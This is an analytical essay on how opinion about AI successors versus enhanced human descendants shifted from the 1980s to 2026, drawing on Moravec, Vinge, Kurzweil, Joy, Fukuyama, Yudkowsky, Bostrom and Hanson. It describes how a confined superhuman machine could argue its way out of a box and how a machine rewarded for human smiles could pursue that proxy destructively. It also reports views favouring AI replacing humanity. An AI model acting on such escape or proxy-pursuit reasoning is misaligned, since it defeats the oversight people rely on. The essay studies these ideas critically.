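# How views on AI versus posthuman succession shifted from the 1990s to the 2020s

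## The two kinds of successor and the evidence for a change of view

Since the late 1980s, engineers, philosophers and novelists have described two ways in which unaltered humans might cease to be the most intelligent beings. People might build machines that outthink them, or they might alter themselves with drugs, genes or implants until they or their children are no longer human in the ordinary sense. Opinion on whether it matters which of the two happens has changed a good deal since 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed the prospect of machines succeeding humans.

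Whether our successors are posthumans or AIs matters to someone who cares mainly about the people now alive, because a person who changes step by step may survive to enjoy the result, whereas a machine could flourish after everyone has died. It matters less to someone who cares about what minds are like and not where they came from. That person would consider a wise and happy machine as good an heir as a wise and happy grandchild, and a better one than a cruel grandchild.

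### Heirs, uploads and handover

An AI successor is an artificial mind that takes over humanity's leading place and is not descended from any human body or brain. A posthuman descendant is a being that began as a human, or was born of humans, and that technology has changed beyond present human limits. The word "descendant" is needed because many writers have used "posthuman" alone for both kinds of successor. Torres (2026), a critic of both prospects, drew nearly the same line in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*. Torres distinguished transformed versions of human beings, who continue our evolutionary lineage, from autonomous AIs that people build from scratch and that displace us like an invasive species on an island.

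An upload, a human mind copied or moved into a computer, falls between the two kinds of successor. Bostrom (2003), in version 2.1 of *The Transhumanist FAQ*, described one method in which technicians scan the connections of a particular brain, perhaps slice by slice under an electron microscope, and then run the same computations on a machine. A slower method would replace neurons one at a time with implants or simulations until none of the original cortex was left. An upload runs on hardware and can copy itself, as an AI can, but its memories and values come from a particular person. Bostrom reported that many philosophers think an upload would be the same person as the original, provided that the right information patterns survive and the person's earlier stages help cause the later ones. People who accept this view will count a world of uploads as a world of surviving humans, while others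 will see machines with dead people's memories. Both positions are harder to apply when there are several copies of one mind.

Replacement, in which humans disappear or lose their place to the heirs, also differs from handover, in which humans survive but deliberately give AI lasting authority over their future. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) distinguished people who welcome human extinction from those who want humanity to live on under an AI's direction. Other writers have combined the two. Sigal Samuel, whom Torres quoted, defined AI successionists in Vox as people who want to hand the world over to AI even if humans go extinct as a result.

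Below, successionism means the view that replacement of humanity by AI is acceptable or good and that nobody should resist it. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) also includes ideologies that present replacement as inevitable. This broader definition covers more people but doesn't imply more support for replacement, because a person can hate an outcome they think is inevitable.

Several terms recur in the debate. Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to exceed human biological limits. The Extropians were a transhumanist movement of the late 1980s to the 2000s, organised around Max More's Extropian Principles. Bioconservatism is opposition to altering human nature by technology, especially by genetic means. Alignment is the research aim of making an AI system pursue the aims and values its makers intend. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc,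 is a movement begun online in 2022 whose supporters want AI developed as fast as possible, but do not necessarily want it to replace humans.

### Vinge's four routes

In March 1993, Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, set out the possible routes to a successor at a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge (1993) forecast in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called this event the Singularity. He argued that existing models of the future would stop working past that point, because superhuman minds would drive progress and design even greater minds.

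He listed four ways to get there:

- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single superhuman entity.
- Interfaces might become so intimate that one could reasonably call the user superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge observed that most people who imagined superhuman minds had an AI project in mind. He called the contrasting approach, through networks and interfaces, "intelligence amplification", or IA. He did not want AI research cut, but he thought IA would be much easier because it adds to a working human mind, whereas an AI project has to work out what a mind is and then build one. He guessed that even in 1993, a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could get top marks in any written intelligence test. His proposals ranged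 from mixed teams of humans and computers in chess tournaments to direct links into the brain, which would be of great use to stroke victims even at 100 bits per second.

The AI side of this line leads to an AI successor, and the IA side leads roughly to a posthuman descendant. The exception is a network that becomes a mind with millions of people as its working parts. Neither label fits it, because it is part machine and part human.

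Vinge's case that AI is dangerous starts from competition. He argued that every advance in automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines and examining their output. Vinge replied that a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly would, over some years of the prisoner's own time, surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free. He thought building rules into the machine would also fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. The result could be human extinction, or what Vinge thought might be worse, such as a world in which the nearest things to people were narrow, obsessively dedicated minds working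 as components of larger ones.

Vinge had hoped to find intelligence amplification (IA) clearly safer than AI, but could not. One of his informal reviewers had warned that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge (1993) made the warning in his own voice in *Technological Singularity*, the version for *Whole Earth Review* that winter. He argued that humans carry millions of years of evolutionary baggage that makes them treat competition as deadly, and that a creature built from nothing might turn out much more benign. This is a safety argument for machine successors, although Vinge's best hope was that "humans themselves would become their own successors" and treat those who stayed as they were kindly.

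Vinge himself then weakened that hope. He argued that a mind living for thousands of years must grow or end up repeating itself like a loop of tape, and that once it has grown enough, it may feel little kinship with the person it used to be. If he was right, even a posthuman descended from a human could eventually become as foreign to us as anything built in a laboratory.

People still distinguish between amplifying humans and replacing them. On 1 May 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted that the company wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people" and "not entities to replace them". Torres (2026), in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, took this as an attempt to calm people alarmed by layoffs. If so, "replace" referred to jobs, and the post is weak evidence of Altman's view on whether AI should replace the human species.

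### What "posthuman" meant

Vinge called the period after the Singularity the "Post-Human era", whichever of the four routes led to it, so he used "post-human" to describe a period more than a kind of being.

The Extropy Institute, the Extropians' organisation, used a narrower sense of "posthuman". In a mailing-list message, *Re: "Post-humanism": The right term?*, Delaney (1999) quoted the institute's definition, by which we are transhuman "to the extent that we seek to become posthuman". A posthuman in this sense is something that people become, which excludes a machine built from scratch. Delaney disliked the term, arguing that overcoming oneself is already part of being human.

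The philosopher Nick Bostrom used both senses at once in *FAQ: General questions* (Bostrom, 1998), a draft posted to the Extropians' list in July 1998. He defined a posthuman as a "human successor that has been transformed" and augmented until it is no longer merely human, then added that posthumans "could be completely synthetic". It is hard to see how a human could be transformed into something completely synthetic, except by uploading, and the draft did not resolve this.

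The 2003 FAQ settled whether the term "posthuman" covers wholly artificial minds. It was published by the World Transhumanist Association, an umbrella body for transhumanist groups in many countries. In it, Bostrom defined posthumans as possible future beings whose basic capacities so far exceed ours that they are no longer unambiguously human by present standards. He listed "completely synthetic artificial intelligences" first among the forms they could take, followed by enhanced uploads and the product of many smaller changes to a biological human. He also warned that the word does not imply that no humans are left.

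By this definition, a robot, an upload or a gene-edited grandchild could each count as posthuman, so a transhumanist who looked forward to a posthuman future in 2003 did not thereby express a preference between altered humans and machines. The author's own usage does not settle the matter either. *Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2003) describes a posthuman as "a radically enhanced human", which points to the narrower sense.

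In the early texts, Bostrom objects to what might happen to existing people, not to heirs made of silicon. He wrote in the FAQ that people are not disposable, and that the aim was to give human beings the option of becoming posthuman, not to replace them with a new breed of super-beings. He also required there that anyone building a superintelligence give it friendliness to humans as its top goal. In *Transhumanist Values* he imagined that all six billion people then alive were killed instantly and painlessly and replaced by six billion others much like them, and he held that we ought to resist this strongly. An objection to silicon heirs as such would fit awkwardly with his rejection of "speciesism", the idea that moral status depends strongly on belonging to a particular species. He allowed that we might prefer future people to be posthuman if their lives would be more worthwhile, whether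 or not any of us could join them. That leaves room for a slow succession in which nobody is killed.

The wide sense of "posthuman" is still in use. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) called superintelligent AI a form of digital posthumanity, eight days after Torres published the distinction between transformed humans and AIs built from scratch.

### What each kind of source can show

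Manifestos are good evidence of doctrine. In the abstract of *The Transhumanist FAQ*, Bostrom described the text as an attempt at a "broadly based consensus articulation" of responsible transhumanism, and its named contributors include Max More, Natasha Vita-More, Anders Sandberg and James Hughes. Such a document shows what a group of active transhumanists would put forward as their common position, but not how many members accepted each answer. Bostrom noted that transhumanists differed over whether they would want to upload, and widely over how probable Vinge's Singularity was.

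The strength of an argument, such as Vinge's claim that competition would defeat any ban, does not depend on how many people accept it. We therefore cannot assume that anyone changed their mind when a good argument was published.

Interviews record one person's view on one day, in answer to the interviewer's questions. Reported private remarks are weaker evidence because they also depend on the reporter. Teslo began with an unnamed man at a large AI company who said that the permanent disempowerment of humanity was not his preferred outcome but that he could see no other. Readers have only Teslo's word for what he said and for how much his opinion counts inside the company. Still, people may say in private what they would never say in public, and excluding all such remarks would bias the record towards what is safe to publish.

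Even a person's exact words can leave their view unclear. In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that sending superintelligence to the stars would count as a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system. The AI critic Gary Marcus, whom Torres quoted, took the post to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Teslo read it more mildly, as a sign that Musk had come to accept the possibility. The one-sentence post supports either reading.

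A poll measures how common a view is only among the people sampled and only for the question they answered. Vinge gave a small example of the first limit. Most participants at an August 1992 workshop agreed with Moravec's estimate that computer hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, but Vinge remarked that a workshop called "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks" was unlikely to attract many sceptics. The second limit matters more for succession, because opposition to an AI handover doesn't show what a respondent thinks of gene-edited descendants. Some percentages don't come from polls. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, repeats from Teslo a figure of 30 to 40 per cent support for handover among AI safety people, which is one writer's estimate.

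The main risk in reading this material is mistaking a change in who writes about succession for a change in what people think. Suppose that in one decade only ten people write about machine heirs, all of them enthusiasts. In the next decade the same ten keep writing, and forty people who always disliked the idea start writing too because it has begun to look possible. The enthusiastic share of published opinion falls from 100% to 20%, though nobody has changed their mind. Enthusiasm can also seem to spread when a few successionists who used to talk among themselves gain large audiences.

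The real debate changed in a similar way. In the 1990s much of the writing came from science-fiction authors, roboticists and mailing-list subscribers. By 2026 the heads of AI companies, their employees, journalists and hostile critics had joined them. Following one person over many years, or asking the same population the same question twice, gives better evidence of a change of view.

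## Books and manifestos, 1988 to 2007: from welcoming machine heirs to opposing human enhancement

### Moravec's artificial progeny

Moravec, then at Carnegie Mellon University, published *Mind Children* in October 1988. In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) treated intelligent machines as the latest in a long series of ways to store information. Genes store the results of evolution but change slowly. Nervous systems that can learn are faster, and language and machinery are faster still. Moravec argued that once artificial minds match human ones, human culture will be able to continue without biology. He called the machines our "artificial progeny", so he thought of them as family even though no human would have turned into one.

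To estimate when this might happen, Moravec started from the retina, the best understood large part of the human nervous system. About a million nerve fibres carry its output to the brain, and each delivers about ten results a second. Programs that detected spots, lines and motion in television pictures needed at least 100 computer instructions per result. Multiplying the three figures gives a billion instructions a second, about the speed of the Cray 2, then the fastest commercial supercomputer. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume. He chose 10,000 as a compromise, which gave 10 trillion instructions a second for the brain.

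By his figures, the cost of computing had fallen a thousandfold every twenty years since the start of the century. At that rate, a supercomputer would match the brain in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty. These dates don't depend much on the factor of 10,000, which looks arbitrary. If costs fall a thousandfold in twenty years, they fall tenfold in just under seven, so scaling by neurons alone or by volume alone would have moved the forecast by only about seven years either way.

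The step from fast hardware to a working mind is more doubtful. Moravec admitted that the AI programs of the 1980s had no common sense, and that a medical program given the symptoms of a faulty car would probably prescribe an antibiotic. He proposed retracing the evolution of animals. Engineers would first build robots that could see and move about, then give them a way to learn from signals of success and trouble, and then, perhaps by 2020, a simulator in which they could rehearse events before meeting them. From about 2030, engineers would add reasoning programs to these robots. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, added that AI performance tends to improve as fast as researchers get access to faster machines, which, if right, makes hardware a fair guide to progress in AI.

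Moravec gave much less attention to whether the robots would treat people well. In 1989, he suggested that a robot able to model other minds could receive a trouble signal whenever it detected distress, which would condition it to act kindly. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) expected intelligent machines to "share our goals and values", which was partly why he viewed them as children. The comparison is much less comforting if the machines do not share those values, a possibility central to Eliezer Yudkowsky's and Nick Bostrom's later work on superintelligence.

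*After Life* also compares the two kinds of heir directly. Moravec considered genetic engineering as a way for people to keep up with their machines and found it inadequate. Engineered humans would still be made of protein, which is stable only within a narrow range of temperature and pressure and is very sensitive to radiation. Their neurons would still switch less than a thousand times a second, while computer components switch billions of times. An engineered superhuman would therefore be "just a second-rate kind of robot", and only "human chauvinists" would think it had an advantage. This argument compares materials and speeds, but does not address whether someone might reasonably care more about a grandchild than about a better machine.

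Moravec did care about taking part himself. He thought a long life would lose much of its point if he had to spend it listening to machines describe their discoveries in baby talk. His solution was to upload the mind gradually. A robot surgeon scans the top few millimetres of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that reproduces their activity. The patient presses a button to switch between the living tissue and the simulation. Once they feel no difference, the surgeon connects the simulation permanently and removes the tissue. The surgeon repeats this layer by layer until the skull is empty. The body then dies, and the patient wakes in a new one.

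Moravec's uploads, like Vinge's thousand-year-old minds, survive as particular people only for a while, so this way of having machine heirs still eventually loses people. Moravec described uploads that copy themselves, merge their memories and borrow each other's skills, until each remembers mostly other people's experiences. Life, death and identity would then "lose their present meaning".

According to a 1999 review of *Robot* in *The Futurist*, he also mused that robots might keep the humans who stayed behind as pets, or like animals in a nature preserve. He welcomed the machines anyway, which suggests that his approval did not depend on humans keeping their status.

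His optimism had opponents from the start. The same review noted that other experts thought computers would take centuries to reach human intelligence, if they ever did. The physicist Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that human understanding involves something no computation can reproduce. If he was right, neither Moravec's robots nor his uploads would understand anything. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had already objected on moral grounds in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), arguing that people should keep some tasks for themselves even if computers become able to do them. Moravec's calculations of computer speed don't resolve either objection, since Penrose denied that speed would produce a mind and Weizenbaum's objection would stand even if it did.

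### The Extropians and self-transformation

The Extropians admired Moravec. Max More put *Mind Children* among the first ten books on the Extropian reading list in both 1996 and 1998, though he warned that listing a book did not imply full agreement with it. More's own doctrine, however, was about people changing themselves, and he revised it often. When a member of the movement wondered whether the Principles had changed, Newstrom listed five versions dated between 1992 and 1998.

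In the August 1992 version, which the Lifeboat Foundation has reposted, More defined self-transformation as a commitment to continual moral, intellectual and physical self-improvement, including through "biological and neurological augmentation". He defined technology's role as overcoming the limits that biology and the environment impose. Neither definition suggests that technology might itself become humanity's heir.

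In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) defined posthumans as "persons of unprecedented physical, intellectual, and psychological capacity" and expected the transhumans of his day to transform themselves into posthumans. He named uploading as a long-term way to conquer death. He listed artificial intelligence as only one of several technologies that would speed the change, along with genetic engineering, virtual reality and migration off the planet. He expected the process to end with people "merging with our intelligent technology in a posthuman synthesis".

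Two years later, More (1998) described the merging as something people do to themselves. In *The Extropian Principles*, he wrote of "integrating our intelligent technology into ourselves" and dropped the passage on uploading. He also called humanity "a transitory stage in the evolutionary development of intelligence", which on its own could have come from Moravec. But his next sentence is about speeding "our move" to a posthuman condition, so existing humans would still be the ones to become posthuman.

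More (2003), in *Principles of Extropy*, kept the posthuman synthesis but removed artificial intelligence from the list of technologies. The change was limited, since intelligent agents and artificial life stayed on the list and More added a definition of "intelligent technology" that covers machines with intelligence of their own. The tone changed more than the doctrine. In 1998 Extropians answered people who said "enough is enough" with "Forward! Upward! Outward!", whereas the practical optimists of 2003 suggested trying again with a fresh approach.

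The Principles also contain an obstacle to replacement that Moravec's books lack. In every version from 1996 on, More rejected coercion, even for the "good of the whole". Someone who accepts this may leave the human species but may not make that decision for everyone else. But the Extropians also wanted to advance every kind of technology as fast as possible, according to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who criticised their libertarian politics. His examples included the Internet, body modification, human-computer synthesis and genetic modification (Goertzel (2000), *The Extropian Creed*). The Principles of these years do not discuss the risk that speeding up the development of machines could lead to the replacement that More's position on coercion rules out.

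### Kurzweil's merger

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, described a future in which nobody would have to choose between altered humans and machines. In *The Web Within Us*, Kurzweil (1999) predicted that by the second half of the twenty-first century there would be no clear distinction between human and machine intelligence. He reasoned that people would enhance their brains with implants, first to treat disease and then, in the 2020s, to improve memory and reasoning. Engineers would also build nonbiological brains by copying the design of the human brain, which billions of microscopic robots would scan from inside its capillaries.

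The implants would produce posthuman descendants, but the copied brains would be AI successors. They would follow the general plan of the human brain without carrying anyone's memories, so they would not be uploads. Kurzweil widened the definition of human to include them. In 1999 he predicted that such machines, "having human origins", would claim to be human and would be very convincing. In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) argued that nonbiological intelligence "should still be considered human" because it comes from human-machine civilisation and rests at least partly on a copy of the human brain. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the book that this article accompanied, he promised an "intimate merger".

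Kurzweil's numbers imply that the biological part of a merged human and machine intelligence would soon be negligible. He put the capacity of a human brain at 10^16 calculations a second, a thousand times Moravec's figure, and that of all human brains together at 10^26. He thought neither would change much, even with genetic engineering. Machine intelligence, he predicted, would vastly exceed the human total by the mid-2040s and be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human thought by the end of the century. Kurzweil accepted this imbalance. He wrote that people would become more "machine" than "human", that real longevity would require leaving biological bodies behind entirely, and that Moravec was right to call even the best engineered organisms inferior robots.

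Kurzweil and Moravec predicted nearly the same world, but Moravec described the minds that would surpass us as our children, while Kurzweil described them as ourselves. The difference matters for a person who lives through the change with implants and a continuous memory. For someone who dies before the implants arrive, or who refuses them, it is only verbal, because the minds that take that person's place are human only by Kurzweil's definition.

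In *'Human' machines*, a 1999 interview with The Christian Science Monitor, Kurzweil acknowledged that his book had left some people depressed. He kept to his forecast in *The Singularity*, a conversation that Edge published, calling the merger with machines part of human destiny and rejecting the idea that human beings are fine the way they are.

### Joy's answer to the optimists

The best-known attack on these forecasts came from Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who had co-chaired a presidential advisory committee on information technology. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", the cover story of Wired in April 2000, he wrote that a conversation with Kurzweil and reading Kurzweil's and Moravec's books had alarmed him. Karin (2000), the director of an American supercomputing partnership, reported that Joy was worried about whether humanity would have any future,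 given what genetics, nanotechnology and robotics might do. Dixon (2000), in *Our Technological Future*, said the essay challenged technologists to consider the moral issues of their work.

Joy accepted much of Moravec's forecast, including the coming of the machines, but opposed the outcome Moravec welcomed. Moravec had observed that biological species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors, and Joy saw no reason to expect humans to be an exception. He also doubted that we could escape by copying ourselves into our technology, questioning whether the result would still be us, or even human.

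Joy thought the new technologies were different because their products could copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, whereas an engineered virus or a self-replicating machine can multiply after a single mistake or malicious act. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large state programmes, while the new dangers might require little more than knowledge. He therefore proposed relinquishment, or giving up research in the most dangerous fields. The obvious objection is Vinge's claim that competition defeats any ban, and Joy's main reply was that nations had already renounced biological weapons.

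Kurzweil partly agreed with Joy. In *Reinventing humanity* he supported a "narrow relinquishment" of certain capabilities, and he mentioned that he and Joy had written in the New York Times criticising the publication of the 1918 influenza genome. He thought broad limits were unethical because they would hold back cures for disease and an end to poverty. He offered ways to manage nanotechnology, but he admitted in the same article that superintelligence, the technology he expected to matter most, "by its nature cannot be controlled".

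### The case against altered humans

In 2002 and 2003, three prominent American texts argued against human enhancement on different grounds. They are the main documents of bioconservatism in this period.

In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued from human nature, which he defined as the behaviour and characteristics typical of the species that arise from genes rather than environment. He thought liberal societies can treat people as equals because everyone shares an essential quality, "Factor X", that remains when accidental differences such as strength, intelligence and looks are set aside. He located this quality in the way human capacities, including the emotions, combine, rather than in any single capacity such as reason or language. If wealthy parents engineer better children, some people may come to have more of this quality than others, and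 the belief in equal rights would lose its foundation. Fukuyama wanted governments to regulate biotechnology before that happened.

Critics can object that Factor X is too vague for anyone to say which genetic changes would damage it. Removing a hereditary disease might count as easily as raising intelligence. Fukuyama's worry about inequality is stronger because it doesn't depend on a theory of human essence, only on rich families buying large advantages that their children then inherit.

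The President's Council on Bioethics advised George W. Bush. The physician and ethicist Leon Kass chaired it, and Fukuyama was a member. Its report *Beyond Therapy* (2003) examined four hopes for biotechnology: better children, superior performance, ageless bodies and happy souls. The council was concerned about safety and fairness, but it also thought some enhancements would be troubling even if they were safe and available to all. Parents who design a child may stop accepting the child as a gift. An athlete or student who succeeds through a drug may have less claim to the success, because the drug did part of what effort and practice normally do. People with very long lives might put things off and not make room for the young.

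The council conceded that the appeal to gifts has a weakness, since nature also gives us smallpox and cancer. People therefore need judgement as well as respect for what is given to decide which gifts to keep. That respect is an attitude they may lose by controlling too much.

In "Protecting the Endangered Human" (2002), the lawyers George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi proposed an international treaty to ban reproductive cloning and inheritable genetic alteration. They predicted that genetically altered people might come to see ordinary humans as inferior and fit for slavery or slaughter, and that ordinary humans, foreseeing this, might attack first. They therefore considered experiments that could divide the species potential weapons of mass destruction, and argued that no scientist or company had the right to conduct them on behalf of everyone else.

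Bostrom answered the bioconservatives' arguments one by one in "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" (2005). He had earlier contrasted the transhumanists' more active approach with many ethical outlooks that he complained reflect "a reactionary attitude to new technologies". In the 2005 paper, he distinguished dignity as moral status, the right to a basic level of respect, from dignity as a quality of being worthy or admirable, which a person can have to a greater or lesser degree. He argued that enhancement need not take moral status from anyone and could increase the second kind of dignity by making people wiser or more self-controlled. He also argued that human nature is not a safe standard for what is good, since it includes our readiness for cruelty as well as our capacity for love.

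Bostrom disputed the prediction of war between two species, pointing out that modern societies already contain people of very unequal ability who mostly live in peace. He argued that enhanced people would probably differ among themselves by degrees and overlap with the unenhanced rather than form a separate group. He added that Western societies had gradually extended full moral status to people who once lacked it, and could extend it again to posthumans.

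This answer works best if change is slow and varied. If a few families or one country quickly gained an enormous advantage, the overlap would disappear and the lawyers' fear would be more reasonable. It would be even more reasonable if a machine outstripped everyone at once, with no gradual series of beings in between. Bostrom's defence of posthuman dignity is therefore a much stronger argument for posthuman descendants than for AI successors.

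### Whether the target moved

Joy's essay and the books of 2002 and 2003 only partly support the view that critics stopped fearing machines and started fearing altered humans, because Joy already feared both. Besides warning about robots, he warned that genetic engineering might split humanity into several unequal species and so undermine the equality on which democracy rests. Fukuyama made a similar argument two years later.

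Fukuyama suspected that computers might come very near to human intelligence, but he could not see how they would acquire human emotions, so he thought it very unlikely that they would ever match what gives people their dignity. This may reassure readers who worry about human uniqueness, but it doesn't address the worry about replacement, because a machine without feelings could still take over. The treaty proposal concerned embryos and inherited genes, and the bioethics council's *Beyond Therapy* concerned biotechnology.

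The topic of the leading critical texts therefore shifted towards biology, but mostly because different people were writing, not because critics of robots had changed their minds. Kass had opposed the engineering of human reproduction since the early 1970s, long before *Mind Children*, and Annas came from health law. Events had also made their subject urgent. Scientists had announced a cloned sheep in 1997 and a draft of the human genome in 2000, while the machines Moravec forecast were still decades away. Even Kurzweil, an optimist about machines, expected the biological questions to come first, dating the full effects of the genetic revolution to 2020 and strong AI to 2029.

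Several of the arguments against altered humans apply to machines with little change. Annas and his colleagues feared a stronger group that regards ordinary people as inferior, and the danger would be the same whether that group were altered humans or machines. Fukuyama's concern for equal rights also applies if machines turn out to have moral status and far greater abilities. The council's worry about children as gifts does not apply, because building a machine does not alter a child. Someone who opposed enhancement on that ground alone in 2003 would have needed a different argument to oppose an AI successor.

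## The arguments since 2008: valueless machines, worthy successors and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in California, argued against AI successors without appealing to gifts, embryos or human equality. He disputed Moravec's premise that the machines we build will share our values, as children do. If the premise is false, a machine could exceed us in every ability and care about nothing we care about.

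### Yudkowsky's case against inherited values

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, began by explaining why people find the premise natural. In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) imagined a biological adaptation that needs ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only one person in 1,024 would have the complete adaptation, so evolution can build complicated machinery only from genes that nearly everyone already has. Humans therefore share almost all their mental machinery, including the basic emotions, and can predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place. As evidence that this habit is hard to drop, he cited a 1996 experiment in which people who heard stories about a computer with sensors covering the whole Earth still pictured it as humanlike.

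An AI need not share any of that machinery. Yudkowsky described a map of all possible minds on which humans occupy one tiny circle, and said that two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person does from a petunia. A child is born inside that circle. Its parents teach it manners and beliefs, but its genes give it the capacity for affection and boredom.

He also warned against assuming that a machine would do something just because it could. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but we should not expect it to unless doing so serves its goals. The warning applies to pessimists too, since an AI that could wipe out humanity would not necessarily do so. Its behavior depends on the goal its builders give it, deliberately or by accident.

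Yudkowsky argued that even a very intelligent machine would not swap a silly goal for a better one, because it would judge any change by the goals it already had. In the same way, he would refuse a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he would judge the pill by his present values. The builders therefore have to get the goal right, and they could easily think they had when they had not. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed training machines to recognise happiness in human faces and voices, and then making that happiness their aim. Yudkowsky thought such a machine might behave well while it was weak, because it could get smiles only by pleasing people, but might cover the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces once it was powerful.

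The map of possible minds is a weaker argument than the others. It shows how strange an AI could be, but engineers don't pick minds at random, and a system that learns from human writing may start much closer to us than a randomly picked mind would. The arguments about the pill and the smiling faces are harder to answer because they apply even when the builders are trying to make something humane.

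Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, added that a successor would have to inherit our values in detail. He imagined a mind that has nearly all of them but lacks boredom, so it finds the best possible experience and replays it forever. A second mind values the feelings of discovery and love but not discovering or loving anything, so it lives in a permanent illusion. A third makes real discoveries but places no value on experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. He admitted he didn't know whether this third mind was possible.

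He was answering people who think it bigoted to want heirs like ourselves. He did not object to a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he could not understand. But he argued that the wish for a varied and surprising future is itself a human value, and that a machine without it would have no reason to bring about such a future. The machine would do whatever its goal required, such as turning everything into paperclips.

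The essay assumes that one set of goals controls the future. If many agents shared power, some might preserve what others neglected. Yudkowsky also left most of the defence to his earlier posts, so the essay itself gives only part of the argument that value is fragile.

In the late 1990s, as a teenager on the Extropians' mailing list, Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to bring about the Singularity as soon as possible. He reasoned that if anything is truly right, a superintelligence would discover it and act on it. By 2001 he was writing about how to make an AI friendly on purpose, and in 2008 he published a series of posts explaining where his younger self had gone wrong. In *Value is Fragile* he recalled science fiction whose heroes embrace every kind of mind, and wrote "I once believed them." He had changed his mind about what an unguided superintelligence would do, but he still welcomed the idea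 of heirs very unlike us.

### Bostrom's unconscious civilisation

Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Some philosophers object that anyone who fully understood morality would be moved to act on it. Bostrom replied that he used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which a machine could have without being moved by moral truths.

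The thesis is modest because it concerns what is possible, not what is likely. When Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan, a critic, to say which step of the argument he denied, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the formulation too full of jargon to judge.

Bostrom also imagined a society of great wealth and technical brilliance in which nobody is conscious, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. Competition among digital minds that can copy and edit themselves could produce such a society. These minds might hand more and more of their work to specialised programs, until whatever enables them to enjoy anything is only a disadvantage against rivals that lack it. The economy would continue to grow after all conscious experience had ended. Uploads could follow this path as easily as AIs, so human ancestry alone does not protect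 against it.

### Enhanced humans and drifting values

Yudkowsky's argument still applies more strongly to AI than to enhanced humans. A woman who doubles her memory with an implant already has the capacities for love, boredom and curiosity. Surgeons or genetic engineers might damage those capacities, but an AI's builders would have to create them.

He nevertheless doubted that enhancement was the safer route. In a section of his 2008 chapter that a blog reposted as *AI versus human intelligence enhancement* (2009), he considered a plan to scan people into computers and upgrade them before anyone built an AI. He argued that a faithful simulation would have to reproduce every biological accident that affects thought, so it would need far more computing power than the brain. Computers that powerful would make it easier to build an AI by brute force, so the AI might well come first. He said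 he might switch jobs if someone found a form of enhancement that was easier and safer than AI, and powerful enough to matter.

By 2025 Yudkowsky was more favourable to enhancement. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares argued that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might learn to notice and correct their own systematic errors. But they did not expect such people to keep up with AI. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, they compared augmented humans to cyborg horses built with 1908 technology to compete with the Model T. Their plan therefore depends on somebody restraining AI first.

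Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who worked in AI research from 1984 to 1993, denied that human descendants would be much safer guardians of our values than AIs. He pointed out that human culture already produces a wide range of values, and that genetic engineering and uploading would widen it. Our remote descendants might hold views that we would find appalling even if nobody ever built an AI, so someone who fears that values will drift has no special reason to fear AI.

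In the Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), Hanson went further and called AIs "literally our descendants". He defined "genes" as whatever parts of us code for our own and our descendants' behaviour, and argued that for at least ten thousand years most of these have been in culture, not DNA. He argued that AIs will carry those genes onward because people are building them to express and value laughter, friendship, music, law and liberty. He compared opponents of AI to people who forbid anyone to leave Earth because settlers in space might one day outnumber those who stayed.

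This argument assumes that an AI that expresses our values also holds them, and Yudkowsky's example of the smiling faces casts doubt on that assumption. Hanson also appealed to natural selection, which he said "does not approve" of favouring one's own generation over later ones. Selection explains why parents love their children, but it doesn't give anyone a duty to love whatever spreads best. People who use contraception are not making a moral mistake just because they leave fewer descendants.

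Hanson's point about drift is better. Lantz observed in *Tales from the Drift Wars* that it makes fear of AI one case of a wider fear of the future. In the discussion of *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, one reader parodied it as the claim that we should accept murder by robots in the next decade because we can't preserve our values forever. Another answered that Hanson expects AIs to start out somewhat human and to keep many of our traits as they grow strange. If he is right, our human and AI descendants differ mainly in how fast they change. If he is wrong, the certainty of slow drift is a poor reason to risk a sudden and total loss. One could also conclude that we should try to slow our human descendants' drift, though that would mean ruling over people who haven't been born yet.

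### Christiano's good successors

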